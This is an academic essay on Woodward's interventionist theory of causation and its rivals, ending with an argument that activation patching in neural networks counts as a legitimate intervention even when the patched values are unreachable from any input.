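The closest world is then one that matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. A small miracle then occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in his brain, and everything afterwards follows the ordinary laws. If determinism is true, a world with no miracle would have to differ from ours throughout its past. A second small miracle could stop the signal, but it would leave fingerprints on the button and a slightly warmer wire, so the world would match ours only approximately from then on. Erasing every trace would require a huge number of miracles.

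Lewis uses "miracle" to mean an event that violates the laws of our world but not those of the world where it happens, since a law with an exception would not be a law. A patched run has a similar structure, with the edit in place of the miracle.

Small miracles and Woodward's interventions both give an event a new cause that is independent of its usual ones. Both also rule out inferring a changed cause from a changed effect. In the barometer example, moving the needle by miracle or by intervention leaves the air pressure as it was. However, a miracle doesn't have to meet Woodward's causal requirements, so the two can lead to different conclusions.

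Suppose one switch turns on a hundred lamps and also rings a bell. Keeping the lamps off one by one would take a hundred small miracles, but a single miracle at the switch would keep them all off. With enough lamps, the miracle at the switch ranks higher for Lewis, and it also silences the bell. So it seems that the bell would have stayed silent if none of the lamps had come on, and therefore that it depends on them. Woodward, who uses a more abstract version of this case, requires us to disconnect the lamps without touching the switch, because the switch affects the bell by a route that doesn't go through the lamps. The bell then still rings, which is surely the right answer.

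A miracle can also have side effects. In another of Woodward's examples, which Glynn discusses, a driver in the left-hand lane misses an exit on the right and arrives late. We want to know what would have happened if the car had been in the right-hand lane. If a miracle instantly moved the car there, other drivers might be so startled that they blocked the exit. The driver would then be late because of the miracle and not the lane, so this miracle would not count as an intervention.

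*Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that Lewis's ranking often fails to keep the past fixed, as he intended it to, for thermodynamically irreversible processes. Reutlinger (2012), in *Getting Rid of Interventions*, and Glynn still think that a theory of causation can do without Woodward's interventions. Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* that it is unclear where to put the miracles unless we already have causal information. In the lamp example, we need to know that the switch also rings the bell before we can tell that the switch is the wrong place for a miracle.

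The two approaches also differ when a supposition doesn't specify an exact value. Suppose Y is 3 if and only if X is 1.5, and X is actually 1.5. Lewis's theory makes it true that if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3, because X is already in that range and the actual world is the closest world to itself. On the interventionist reading, a counterfactual must hold however the intervention makes its supposition true. This one is therefore false, because setting X to 2 would also put X in the range, but Y would not be 3.

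### Suppositions that are strictly impossible

Lewis's theory can handle suppositions about the moon's orbit and Nixon's neurons because a world that breaks our laws is still a possible world. It has more trouble with suppositions that are logically or metaphysically impossible. As *Williamson on Counterpossibles* explains, there is no world where such a supposition is true, so any conclusion holds trivially in all the closest worlds where it is true, and every counterfactual that starts from it is true.

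French (2024), in *Reflection*, gives the example of Sally squaring the circle, which mathematicians have proved impossible with a ruler and compass. On the standard theory, it is true both that we would be surprised if she did it and that we would not be. Some philosophers accept this result, but it would be disastrous for a theory that defines causes by what would happen under interventions.

Suppose that changing a raven into a kitten is strictly impossible. Then any claim about what would happen if someone did it is automatically true, including both that there would be an earthquake in Japan and that there would not. If X causes Y whenever Y would change under an intervention on X, the claim that there would be an earthquake would make the raven's species a cause of earthquakes. The same argument would make it a cause of anything else.

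Woodward therefore argues that interventionist counterfactuals need different truth conditions from those in Lewis's theory. His possibility constraint also blocks the argument directly, because a causal claim requires a possible intervention as well as a change in Y. If the intervention is impossible, the causal claim is false or has no clear meaning, even if the counterfactual is automatically true.

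Setting interventions avoid the problem differently, by removing the equation for the variable they set. In the toy network, x = 0 and h1 = 1 contradict the equation h1 = x. If that equation remained, the supposition would be impossible, and on the standard theory both "y would be 6" and "y would be 7" would be true. With the equation removed, there is no contradiction, and only "y would be 6" is true.

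## Objections that the condition is idle, too weak or too generous

Pearl's setting operation gives a definite answer once the variable's old equation is removed, so it is fair to ask what an imagined intervention adds. Woodward doesn't require that anyone carry out the intervention, or even that the laws of nature permit it. Some philosophers conclude that the intervention adds nothing to his theory. Others think it makes the theory worse, either because it implies that birth control pills cause epilepsy or because it allows causal claims that have no definite meaning.

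### Whether imagined interventions do any work

In *Getting Rid of Interventions*, Reutlinger starts from Woodward's aim of explaining what causal claims mean. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Woodward explains "X causes Y" through counterfactuals about interventions on X.
2. These interventions need only be logically possible, so all they do is help us suppose that X has a different value.
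3. We can suppose this without them, for instance by imagining that a small miracle changes X.
4. The theory therefore works equally well without interventions, and what remains is an ordinary counterfactual theory of causation.

An earlier, less critical paper makes the second step look plausible. Reutlinger (2011), in *Is Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis a Meta-Philosophical Problem for Theories of Causation?*, describes interventions as recipes for bringing about or imagining the situation that a counterfactual starts from. If we want to know what would have happened if Dutch inflation had been 2.5 per cent in 2008, we can treat the intervention as a command to suppose that it was. But if an intervention is only a command to suppose something, we could suppose it without the command.

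Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the two theories disagree about particular cases. A theory that lets a miracle set any variable to any value implies the causal claims about ravens and spacetime that his own theory lets us deny. He concedes that this counts in his favour only if those claims are wrong, so his reply shows that the condition makes a difference but not that it improves the theory.

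In more ordinary cases, requiring interventions to be possible excludes almost nothing, since everyone can conceive of an intervention on a drug or a barometer. The important restrictions there are Woodward's four causal requirements, especially the one that forbids the change from affecting Y by another route. A miracle can violate that requirement, as the example of the lamps and the bell showed, so Reutlinger's third step works only with some rule about where the miracles occur.

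Reutlinger also argues that anyone who keeps merely logically possible interventions will evaluate counterfactuals wrongly. The moon example suggests how this could happen. A world where something drags the moon into a new orbit without pulling on the sea may have different laws from ours, and in some conceivable worlds with different laws, the moon doesn't affect the tides. Logical possibility alone gives us no reason to exclude those worlds. Woodward's current wording does, because it requires a well-grounded theory that determines what would happen. We keep Newton's account of how the moon affects the sea and suspend only whatever would have prevented the change in orbit. So the objection is good against the 2003 wording on its own, but much weaker against the current one.

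A related argument concerns the universe as a whole. Woodward, following Pearl, has held that causal claims don't apply to it because there is nothing outside it to intervene. In *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, Reutlinger imagines a universe of particles that obey Newton's laws, then adds a particle from a hypothetical environment, which changes the velocity of one of the others. This scenario involves no contradiction, so an intervention on the state of the universe is logically possible, and the state at one time can cause the state at a later time after all.

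Woodward could answer that the extra particle would go on pulling the others, and so would affect the later state by a route that bypasses the earlier state. We could suppose that the particle vanishes once it has changed the earlier state, but Newton's theory doesn't cover vanishing particles. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the details of the imagined intervention rather than on the idea that a closed system leaves no room for interventions.

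### Glynn's rule for placing miracles

Glynn offers a rule for where the miracles should go because he wants to avoid circularity. Woodward defines an intervention partly by what it does and doesn't cause, so his theory uses causation to explain causation. Glynn hopes for a reductive theory, which would explain causation in non-causal terms.

Lewis's ranking of possible worlds gives the wrong answer about the lamps, because it counts a world with one miracle at the switch as closer to the actual world than a world with a hundred miracles at the lamps. Glynn stipulates the relevant worlds instead of deriving them from a ranking. To work out what would have happened if no lamp had come on, we consider worlds where a separate miracle stops each lamp at the moment it was due to light. The switch still works in those worlds, so the bell rings. We can choose these worlds without knowing beforehand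 that the switch and the bell are connected.

A miracle at the last moment creates trouble for the driver in the left-hand lane, whose car would startle everyone by jumping to the right. Glynn's full definition therefore lets us hold some of the actual facts in place. An event c causes a later event e if we can choose some set of things that actually happened, or failed to happen, between c and e, such that e does not occur in worlds where

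- history matches ours until the time of c,
- the smallest miracle that will do the job then removes c, and
- everything in the chosen set stays as it actually was, with the help of further small miracles where necessary.

In the driver's case, the set includes the facts that no collision occurred, that nobody swerved and that no air rushed into the empty space in the left lane. If these facts hold, the car takes the exit and the driver arrives on time, so being in the left lane caused the delay.

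Glynn's third clause has a purpose beyond rescuing this example. Suppose one gunman shoots and kills a victim while another stands ready to fire if the first does not. The first shot caused the death, even though the victim would have died without it. If we hold fixed the fact that the second gunman never fired, removing the first shot saves the victim, so the definition correctly identifies that shot as the cause.

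Woodward's objection that we can't place miracles without causal knowledge is weak against this rule, since the rule places each miracle at the event in question. The objection is stronger against Glynn's wish to keep causal models as well, because the arrows in a model show which variables directly affect which others, and Woodward doubts that Lewis's theory can supply that information. The rule also excludes backwards causation by stipulation, since it assumes that history before c stays the same. Glynn thinks this drawback may be acceptable.

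If Glynn is right, then for single events we can replace Woodward's causal requirements with a rule about miracles. We would still have to decide whether the supposed change makes sense, for example whether a miracle could make a raven stop being a raven and yet remain the same animal.

### Birth control pills and epilepsy

Marcellesi makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the possibility condition has absurd consequences. Let P be 1 if a woman regularly takes birth control pills and 0 if she doesn't, and let E be 1 if she has epilepsy and 0 if she doesn't. Taking the pill does not cause epilepsy. But under Woodward's definition in *Making Things Happen*, P is a direct cause of E, relative to these two variables, if some possible intervention on P will change E.

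A world where women who start taking the pill because of an intervention always develop epilepsy would have very different biology from ours, but its description contains no contradiction, so it is logically possible. It contains an intervention on P that changes E, so by the definition, the pill causes epilepsy. The same argument works for almost any two variables, unless a logical connection between them rules it out.

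The trouble comes from how much the word "possible" covers. If I stands for "an intervention on P occurs" and C for "E changes", the definition taken literally requires

possibly (I and C)

whereas Woodward presumably means

possibly I; and if I were the case, C would be the case.

The strange world satisfies the first formula. It has no bearing on the second, provided that the counterfactual is about women with our biology.

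Marcellesi anticipates this answer. He notes that Woodward refers to "the counterfactuals" in his definition even though it contains no "would", and that some of Woodward's later papers state the definition in openly counterfactual terms. He argues that the counterfactual version has the same defect as the original. One reason to think so is that a counterfactual concerns worlds where the intervention occurs, and something has to determine which of those worlds matter. If the wording leaves this open, nothing excludes the world where the pill causes epilepsy.

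Marcellesi holds that a stronger kind of possibility would not help, whether conceptual, metaphysical or physical. Even requiring physical possibility would let in coincidences, since the laws of nature allow a woman to start taking the pill and then develop epilepsy because of a head injury. That requirement would also exclude the clean change in the moon's orbit that Woodward needs.

Marcellesi thinks Lewis's ranking of worlds might solve the problem, because a world with our laws is closer to ours than one with a different biology. But the ranking relies on laws of nature, and interventionism was supposed to explain causation without them. Marcellesi argues that if we are willing to rely on laws, we may as well choose a theory that uses them to explain what causation is in non-causal terms, as the theories of the philosophers Tim Maudlin and Ned Hall do.

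The last option is to count only worlds where the causal model's equations hold, apart from the one the intervention replaces. The model for P and E has no arrow from P to E, so changing P does not change E, which is the right answer about the pill. But we were supposed to use the definition to decide whether to draw that arrow, and Marcellesi calls this circularity vicious.

Woodward usually answers the charge of circularity by saying that we can tell whether something is an intervention on X with respect to Y without already knowing whether X causes Y. We do need to know other things, such as whether the intervention affects Y by a route that doesn't go through X. This is a good defence of how experiments work, since researchers can assign the pill at random and discover whether it affects epilepsy. But it doesn't address Marcellesi's objection, which is about what makes the counterfactual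 true.

Woodward's current condition, that a well-grounded theory should determine what would happen, excludes the strange world because no well-grounded theory of the human body connects the pill with epilepsy in that way. But this exclusion relies on what we know about our own world, including a good deal about what causes what, so Marcellesi is right that the definition cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the concept.

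In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) similarly argues that Woodward's conditions are circular and therefore too weak to define causation, but that part of the theory states a true sufficient condition for it. That part can support rules for drawing causal conclusions from interventions, which is what most scientists want from the theory.

Marcellesi later lost interest in the attack. In the introduction to his thesis, *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy* (2016), he explains that he had come to see Woodward's theory as little more than a variant of older theories based on probability or counterfactuals. His considered objection is therefore closer to Reutlinger's than to his own pill example.

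### False or meaningless

The definition also leaves unclear whether "X causes Y" is false or meaningless when no intervention on X is possible. Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* distinguishes four readings of the definition, which differ in how they connect the intervention, the requirement that other variables stay fixed, and the change in Y.

- **Conditional:** there could be something such that, if it is an intervention on X and the other variables stay fixed, Y changes.
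- **Mixed:** there could be an intervention on X such that, if the other variables stay fixed, Y changes.
- **Conjunctive:** there could be an intervention on X while the other variables stay fixed and Y changes.
- **Precondition:** if there could be an intervention on X while the other variables stay fixed, then X causes Y if and only if Y changes. If there couldn't be, the claim that X causes Y has no clear meaning.

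Baumgartner thinks Woodward intended the conjunctive reading in 2003 and switched to the precondition reading, without saying so, in a 2008 paper on mental causation. In that paper, Woodward wrote that a causal claim is "illegitimate or ill-defined" if the interventions it involves are impossible for logical or conceptual reasons.

Baumgartner compares the readings using a popular view about how large-scale phenomena, such as mental states, relate to small-scale ones, such as brain states. On this view, a mental state M is distinct from the brain state P that underlies it, but M cannot change unless P changes. A later mental state M\* depends on a later brain state P\* in the same way. Many philosophers who hold this view want to say that M causes both M\* and P\*.

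An intervention on M with respect to P\* is impossible, because any change in M brings a change in P, and P affects P\* by a route that doesn't go through M. An intervention on M with respect to M\* may be possible, because on this view P doesn't cause M\*. P causes P\*, which underlies M\* without causing it. But we still can't change M while holding P fixed. An intervention on a variable X with respect to itself is also impossible, because any change to X is necessarily a change to X.

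| Claim | Conditional | Mixed | Conjunctive | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every variable causes itself | true | false | false | meaningless |
| M causes P\* | true | false | false | meaningless |
| M causes M\* | true | true | false | meaningless |

These philosophers want the answers to be false, true and true. No column has that combination, so Baumgartner suspects that they switch readings between cases.

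On the first three readings, "could" also covers the change in Y, so Marcellesi's pill counts as a cause on all three. The precondition reading leaves open which of many possible interventions should decide whether the pill is a cause. Like the others, it needs a separate claim about what would happen in a world with our biology.

The claim that the raven's species causes its colour is false on the conjunctive reading. On the precondition reading, it is neither true nor false, or at least cannot be evaluated within interventionism. Baumgartner distinguishes these last two options and thinks Woodward favours the stronger one, that there is no fact of the matter. The weaker one seems easier to defend, because another theory of causation could still settle whether the claim is true.

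### The many ways of losing weight

Statisticians have their own reasons to worry about interventions that nobody has described. In the approach associated with Rubin and Holland, the effect of a treatment on a person is

Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is the outcome if the person receives the treatment and Y₀ is the outcome if the same person doesn't. We can observe only one of the two, but both have to be well defined. This is hard to make sense of if the supposed treatment is a person's sex or race, and in 1986 the approach acquired the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Marcellesi places Woodward in the same camp, since all three connect causal claims with the results of hypothetical experiments, but argues in a later chapter that race can be a cause.

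Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, apply a stricter version of this idea to a variable that people can change. Many studies had estimated the effect of obesity on mortality by comparing people with different body mass indexes (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Hernán and Taubman object that these studies don't specify how a person's BMI would be changed, and that different methods may lead to different mortality even if the person ends up with the same BMI.

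Suppose a man 1.75 metres tall weighs 98 kilograms, giving him a BMI of 32, and lowers it to 25 by losing about 21 kilograms. With invented numbers, his risk of dying within ten years might fall from 10 to 6 per cent if he exercised and to 8 per cent if he only dieted, but rise to 20 per cent if he lost the weight through illness. All three routes lead to a BMI of 25, so there seems to be no single risk he would have had "if his BMI had been 25".

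This suggests that Woodward's condition is too generous, because it accepts an intervention on BMI without requiring any such details. He can partly answer that exercise fails his requirements, because it strengthens the heart as well as reducing weight and so affects mortality by a route that bypasses BMI. Illness fails them even more clearly. If we exclude every method with side effects, the remaining ones may all have the same effect on mortality.

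Pearl (2018) develops this reply in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* He accuses Hernán and Taubman of confusing the supposition that obesity is at some level with the means of getting it there. By definition, do(obesity = x) doesn't depend on those means. Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" adding 1 per cent to the fat in a certain muscle and letting the body respond as it normally would. Diet and exercise are different variables, and we can ask separately about do(diet = z) or do(exercise = w).

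Hernán and Taubman describe the problem as a failure of consistency, the principle that if someone received treatment x, their outcome under x is the one we observed. Pearl replies that consistency is a theorem in his framework. If obesity is already at level x, replacing its equation with the constant x leaves every later variable unchanged. The principle appears to fail only when we include the side effects of a particular method of changing obesity.

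He also points out that scientists constantly discuss the effects of things they can't adjust separately. The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas:

PV = nRT

where R is a constant. To raise the pressure by 10 per cent, we could pump in 10 per cent more gas, raise the absolute temperature by 10 per cent, or squeeze the gas into ten-elevenths of its volume. Each method has side effects of its own, but nobody thinks this makes it meaningless to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl adds that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

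The gas law supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Pearl draws from it. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that to set a variable, we freeze the factors that influence it and then change the variable alone. With V, n and T frozen, the gas law allows only one pressure, so changing the pressure alone would violate the law. We can ignore this problem for tyres because the ride responds to the pressure in much the same way however we produce it.

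But a person can reach a BMI of 25 by losing fat or by losing muscle, and these have different consequences even if the method has no side effects. Pearl accepts that BMI is a coarse stand-in for obesity, which he thinks we should describe with several factors. He also says that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" leads to a range of results rather than one. Without further detail, "set BMI to 25" looks like that kind of instruction.

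Hernán and Taubman are therefore right about BMI, but it doesn't follow that every causal claim must come with a feasible method. The test is whether different ways of giving a variable its value have the same consequences. Woodward's definition is also less vulnerable to this objection than it first appears, because it requires only that some possible intervention on X would change Y. That could be true of BMI and mortality even if no single number is the effect of BMI on mortality.

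### Cartwright on tests and policies

Cartwright raises two objections to interventionism in *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007). One is that it is operationalist, because it confuses causation with one way of testing for it. Operationalism is the view that a scientific concept means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it, so "length", for example, just means what we get by laying down rulers.

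Woodward isn't strictly an operationalist, because operationalists tie concepts to procedures that people can carry out, and he accepts interventions that nothing in the universe could bring about. But the complaint doesn't depend on the label. One can define causation without mentioning interventions, as Cartwright herself had done earlier. In Reutlinger's summary of her proposal, C causes E if C makes E more probable in every situation where the other causes of E are held constant. If smokers exercised more than other people and exercise strongly prevented lung cancer, smokers might have less lung cancer overall, but smoking would still raise the risk among people who exercise equally.

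Her definition is circular too, since it mentions the other causes of E, so it has no advantage over Woodward's in that respect. But it does suggest that the link between causation and intervention is looser than he thinks. Strandin agrees with her that manipulation matters because it helps us learn about causes, not because causal claims are about manipulation.

Her other complaint is that surgical counterfactuals, which change one variable and nothing else, are "impostors". As Pearl reports the objection, people who evaluate a policy usually want to know what would happen if it were put into effect. A real policy may change many things at once, some of them unforeseen. A surgical counterfactual leaves out those other changes, so it answers a different question.

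Pearl replies that his methods can also handle policies that change several variables, provided the model describes those changes. He adds that researchers often want to know the effect of the ideal change for its own sake. For example, no law or campaign available today can stop people from smoking, but a government can ban cigarette advertising. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, and not only the effect of advertising, because the effect of smoking is a fairly stable fact about human bodies. The effect of advertising depends on how a particular population responds to it, so it is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

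Pearl goes on to claim that if smoking had no effect on cancer, we could safely conclude that a higher cigarette tax would not reduce cancer rates. This goes too far, and the reason is the one Cartwright gives. In the simplest case, where effects add up in proportion, the total effect of a policy is

ab + c

where a is the effect of the policy on smoking, b is the effect of smoking on cancer, and c is the effect of the policy on cancer by all other routes. Suppose that a tax lowers the share of people who smoke by 4 percentage points, and that each point of smoking adds 3 cancer deaths per 100,000 people. If some smokers switch to chewing tobacco, which adds 2 deaths, the total change is −12 + 2, or 10 fewer deaths. If b were 0, the tax would cause 2 extra deaths. If c were instead negative, perhaps because the tax paid for cancer screening, the tax would save lives even though smoking was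 harmless.

The surgical counterfactual gives us b, a real fact about smoking that we can combine with a and c to evaluate many policies. The name "impostor" fits only when someone presents b as a forecast of what the tax will do.

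## Whether a patch to an unreachable value meets the condition

No government can stop a population from smoking while changing nothing else, but a researcher can make that kind of clean change to an activation with a few lines of code. Someone might still deny that the change is an intervention if the new value is unreachable. The argument would go roughly as follows:

1. An activation is a function of the input.
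2. The new value, or combination of values, lies outside what that function yields for any permitted input.
3. Therefore no intervention can produce it.
4. A causal claim needs a possible intervention, so a counterfactual about that value can't support one.

The first premise is true of every trained network, the second is true of the patches in dispute, and the fourth step relies on Woodward's view of causation. But the third step doesn't follow from the first two. Woodward explains his condition with examples such as tides and ravens, so applying it to activations extends his view, and he might not accept every resulting conclusion.

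### Why the third step fails

The third step assumes that only the input can give an activation its value. An intervention overrides a variable's usual causes, so it doesn't matter that those causes could never have produced the new value. For example, a person can push a barometer's needle down when air pressure is high, even though high pressure doesn't produce a low reading.

To patch an activation, a program pauses partway through the forward pass, overwrites the activation in memory, and resumes. This is an ordinary physical process in a computer chip, and researchers do it routinely. The remaining code determines the patch's effect. If a researcher sets a ReLU unit's output to −2 and its outgoing weight is 3, the next layer receives −6 from that unit, even though the unit could not produce a negative number on its own.

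Woodward requires only a coherent description of the change and a theory that determines its consequences. A researcher who patches an activation actually makes the change, and the program itself serves as the theory. The patch therefore meets even the requirement of physical possibility, which Woodward rejects as too strict because of cases like the moon's effect on the tides. The researcher also doesn't need to imagine a small miracle, unlike in Reutlinger's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses.

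A patch must also satisfy Woodward's four causal requirements, and a simple overwrite does. It cuts the activation off from its usual causes, it affects the output only through that activation, the new value doesn't depend on the current input, and everything computed earlier or in parallel stays the same. The third requirement needs more care if the new value is computed from the current run, for example by doubling the activation. The input then affects both the size of the edit and, by other routes, the output. Researchers can avoid confusing the two effects by comparing edited and unedited runs on the same input.

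Steering doesn't quite meet the first requirement, because the old equation still contributes to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader notion that covers this case, Eberhardt and Scheines's "soft" intervention. A soft intervention adds an independent source of variation to a variable without cutting off its usual causes, as when an experimenter gives people random amounts of money on top of their income.

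*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly treats activation patching and many ablation studies as interventions on the original network. It treats which prompts and components to test as a separate question, and describes the distribution of tests as "not a new causal semantics".

Some edits fail Woodward's condition. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and someone changes a token's number to 200,000. The program looks up a row of the embedding table that doesn't exist and stops with an error, so there is no output for a counterfactual to describe. One common 16-bit number format can't hold anything above 65,504, so trying to set an activation to a million results in a different value. Both edits fail because the program can't hold or use the new value, not merely because no input produces it.

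### When the definition calls for an unreachable state

Woodward's theory sometimes requires the very states that the argument would forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a variable X that affects Y both directly and through a third variable Z, with the two effects cancelling out. With simple numbers, the equations could be

Z = 2X

Y = 2X − Z

If we change only X, Y stays at 0 because Z changes with X. But if we hold Z at 0 and set X to 1, Y becomes 2. Woodward therefore counts X as a direct cause of Y, even though X has no overall effect on Y. If X copied the input of a network, no input would produce X = 1 together with Z = 0, so the test for a direct cause would require a jointly unreachable state.

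Language models raise the same issue. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A whose output feeds another component B. (They call a state "reachable" if an experiment produces it, whether or not any input would.) Suppose we summarise each output with one number, and that B follows the rule b = 2a + 1. In the unedited run, a = 1 and b = 3. Patching A to 2 makes B recompute to 5, while patching B to 7 leaves A at 1. Now take the expression

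(a − 1)(b − 2a − 1)

The expression is zero after either patch, and after any other patch to A alone or B alone. Two theories of how A and B affect the output could differ by any multiple of it and still predict the same result for every such experiment. To tell them apart, a researcher has to control both components. The expression equals 2 when a = 2 and b = 7, and −2 when A is patched to 2 and B is held at its old value of 3.

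Kadu and colleagues measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the mean square of the corresponding expression was more than ten times as large when they patched both components at once as when they patched one at a time. They also examined a known circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies which person a sentence refers to. In this circuit, an attention head called a Name Mover receives information from an earlier S-Inhibition head. The researchers changed the earlier head's output and compared two runs, one with the Name Mover's output held at its original value and one with it replaced. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. The researchers call this result exploratory, but it answers a clear causal question, and almost certainly no prompt produces the combinations it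 depends on.

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, objects that setting neurons to zero puts the network in a state that no input can produce, which disrupts the coordination between neurons. His method instead changes the input until the chosen neurons become inactive, so every state along the way is reachable, and records which other neurons change with them.

But this isn't an intervention on those neurons in Woodward's sense. In the toy network, changing the input can lower h1 only by lowering x, which also lowers h2, and h2 affects the output by a route that doesn't pass through h1. In a small network that Bleher built by hand to sort points into four quadrants, for example, the links that appear first run in both directions between first-layer neurons and the later neuron they feed. The later neuron can't cause the earlier ones, so the links don't tell us which neurons affect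 which. They are still useful for Bleher's aim, which is to find groups of neurons that jointly encode a feature.

### Whether the edited program is still the same model

A critic could accept that researchers overwrite memory but say that they are then studying a different program. The original model has a line of code that computes h1 from x, and in the patched run that line no longer determines h1.

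Every intervention of Pearl's kind replaces an equation in this way. If replacing an equation were enough to make the system a different one, no such experiment could tell us about the original system. The edit must leave the other mechanisms alone, and a patch does, because the weights and all the later instructions stay exactly the same. Biologists can rarely change one mechanism without affecting others. Millière and Buckner compare patching with optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify neurons so that light can activate them, and with experiments that remove a gene. But an animal that grows up without a gene may develop differently in many other ways.

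The critic is right that it matters which program we are talking about. Since h1 and h2 always have the same value in the toy network, software that optimises code might store one number, h, and use it in both places:

y = h + 10 × ReLU(h − h − 0.5) = h

This version gives the same outputs as the original for both inputs. But setting h to 1 while x is 0 now gives 1 instead of 6, and h1 and h2 can no longer differ. The 6 is therefore a fact about the first program and doesn't follow from the relationship between inputs and outputs. A patch can be a good intervention on one program and still provide no information about another that computes the same function.

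### Ties that hold by definition

A better objection is that some activations are related by definition rather than by cause. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, give an example from medicine. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, if we ignore a third type. Standard causal models let us set all three at once, for example LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. But 120 and 70 make 190, so no intervention could do this.

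Woodward's response is a condition he calls independent fixability, which Baumgartner quotes in full in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. A set of variables satisfies it if interventions can set each variable to any value it could take individually, while separate interventions set the others to any of their own values. Whether this is possible, in the relevant sense, depends only on definitional, logical, mathematical, part-whole or metaphysical relations. Causal relations don't count against it, because interventions break them.

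LDL, HDL and total cholesterol fail the condition. We could remove one of them from the model, but Woodward prefers to revise his definition of causation. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011, published in a journal in 2015), he argues that his critics are mistaken about what we should hold fixed. To learn whether total cholesterol affects heart disease, we shouldn't try to change the total while holding LDL and HDL constant, just as no one testing a drug would try to change its visible properties while keeping its chemistry the same. In Baumgartner's reconstruction of the revised definition, an intervention on a variable may also change variables related to it by definition.

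Beckers and colleagues formalize similar ideas by adding constraints to the usual causal equations. A solution must satisfy both the equations and the constraints. "If X were set to x, Y would be y" is true if Y is y in every solution after X = x replaces the equation for X. If there are no solutions, every such claim is trivially true, as with the claims about Sally squaring the circle.

They also introduce an operation called disconnection, which removes a variable's equation without choosing a new value for the variable. Suppose the temperature is 35 degrees Celsius, a patient will get heat stroke at 40, and the model has separate Celsius and Fahrenheit variables, with a constraint that they agree. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 and leave the Celsius equation in place, the constraint can't be met and the model has no solution. If we also disconnect the Celsius variable, the constraint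 makes its value 40 and the patient gets heat stroke.

None of this work discusses activations, but its tests are easy to apply to them. Like total cholesterol, the residual stream is a sum, in this case of the embedding and the layers' outputs. In the earlier example, those parts are 2, 1 and 4, and a researcher changes the total from 7 to 10. If "the stream" is just another name for the sum, this is a contradiction unless one of the parts changes. We can fix it by disconnecting the output of the last layer before the patch from its inputs and setting it to 7 instead of 4. Later layers use only the total, so even on this reading, the patch has exactly the same effect on the rest of the run as a legitimate intervention on that layer's output.

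But the program usually stores the total separately, so the stream is more than a name for the sum of its parts, and a researcher can override the addition that produced it. By contrast, if a researcher takes the average of ten neurons and calls it "layer activity", the program never stores or uses that average, and nobody can change it while holding all ten neurons fixed. For the purposes of a patch, then, the relation between two quantities is causal if the program stores them separately and later steps read them separately.

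Attention weights are a harder case. Take the earlier weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose the corresponding positions supply the values 10, 20 and 30. The attention layer normally returns 7 + 4 + 3 = 14. If a researcher sets the first weight to 0 and leaves the others alone, the program simply returns 7. As stored numbers, the weights are independently fixable. But if we think of them as shares of the model's attention, they have to sum to 1, and the missing 0.7 must go somewhere:

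| How the missing 0.7 is shared out | New weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All to the second position | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 21 |
| All to the third position | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 28 |
| In proportion to the old weights | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 23.3 |

Unlike "write 0 in the first position", the instruction "set the first share to 0" is therefore ambiguous until the researcher chooses one of these options.

The two activations in the toy network don't have this problem. They always agree, but only because both copy x. This is a causal tie, like the one between a barometer reading and a storm, so it doesn't violate independent fixability. In the optimised program, however, "h1" and "h2" are two names for one stored number, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so setting h1 to 1 and h2 to 0 would be a contradiction.

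A formal causal model, as Beckers and colleagues define it, lists the possible values of every variable. If the list for a ReLU unit contains only non-negative numbers, the model can't represent setting the unit to −2. But that would be an odd list to choose, since the program's memory and later layers accept negative numbers. The raven's problem doesn't arise here, because the same piece of memory can hold 5 and then −2.

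Pointing to what scientists do doesn't settle every dispute about definitional ties. Baumgartner and Casini argue that an ideal intervention requires manipulating a part and its whole independently, which we can't do. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that scientists manipulate parts and wholes all the time, so something must be wrong with the argument. But Baumgartner and Casini could accept that scientists do this and deny that the manipulations are independent. For activations, we can also get evidence by inspecting the program to see which numbers it stores separately.

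### Raising a concept without naming a vector

Researchers often describe a patch in terms of a concept, such as truthfulness. The claim "If the model's truthfulness were higher, it would admit its mistake" is less precise than a claim about a particular activation. It doesn't specify the vector, strength, layer or token positions used to raise truthfulness, and different choices may have different effects. Hernán and Taubman's example of body mass index has much the same problem.

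Even naming a direction isn't always enough. Beckers and colleagues describe a point in the plane by its horizontal and vertical coordinates and also by its distance and angle from the origin. There are several ways to change its horizontal coordinate, depending on what stays fixed. The same is true of an activation. Suppose it has only two coordinates, (3, 4), and that the first represents truthfulness. A researcher who wants to raise the first coordinate to 4 could do any of the following:

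| What stays fixed | New activation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The second coordinate | (4, 4) | 5.66 |
| The angle | (4, 5.33) | 6.67 |
| The length | (4, 3) | 5 |

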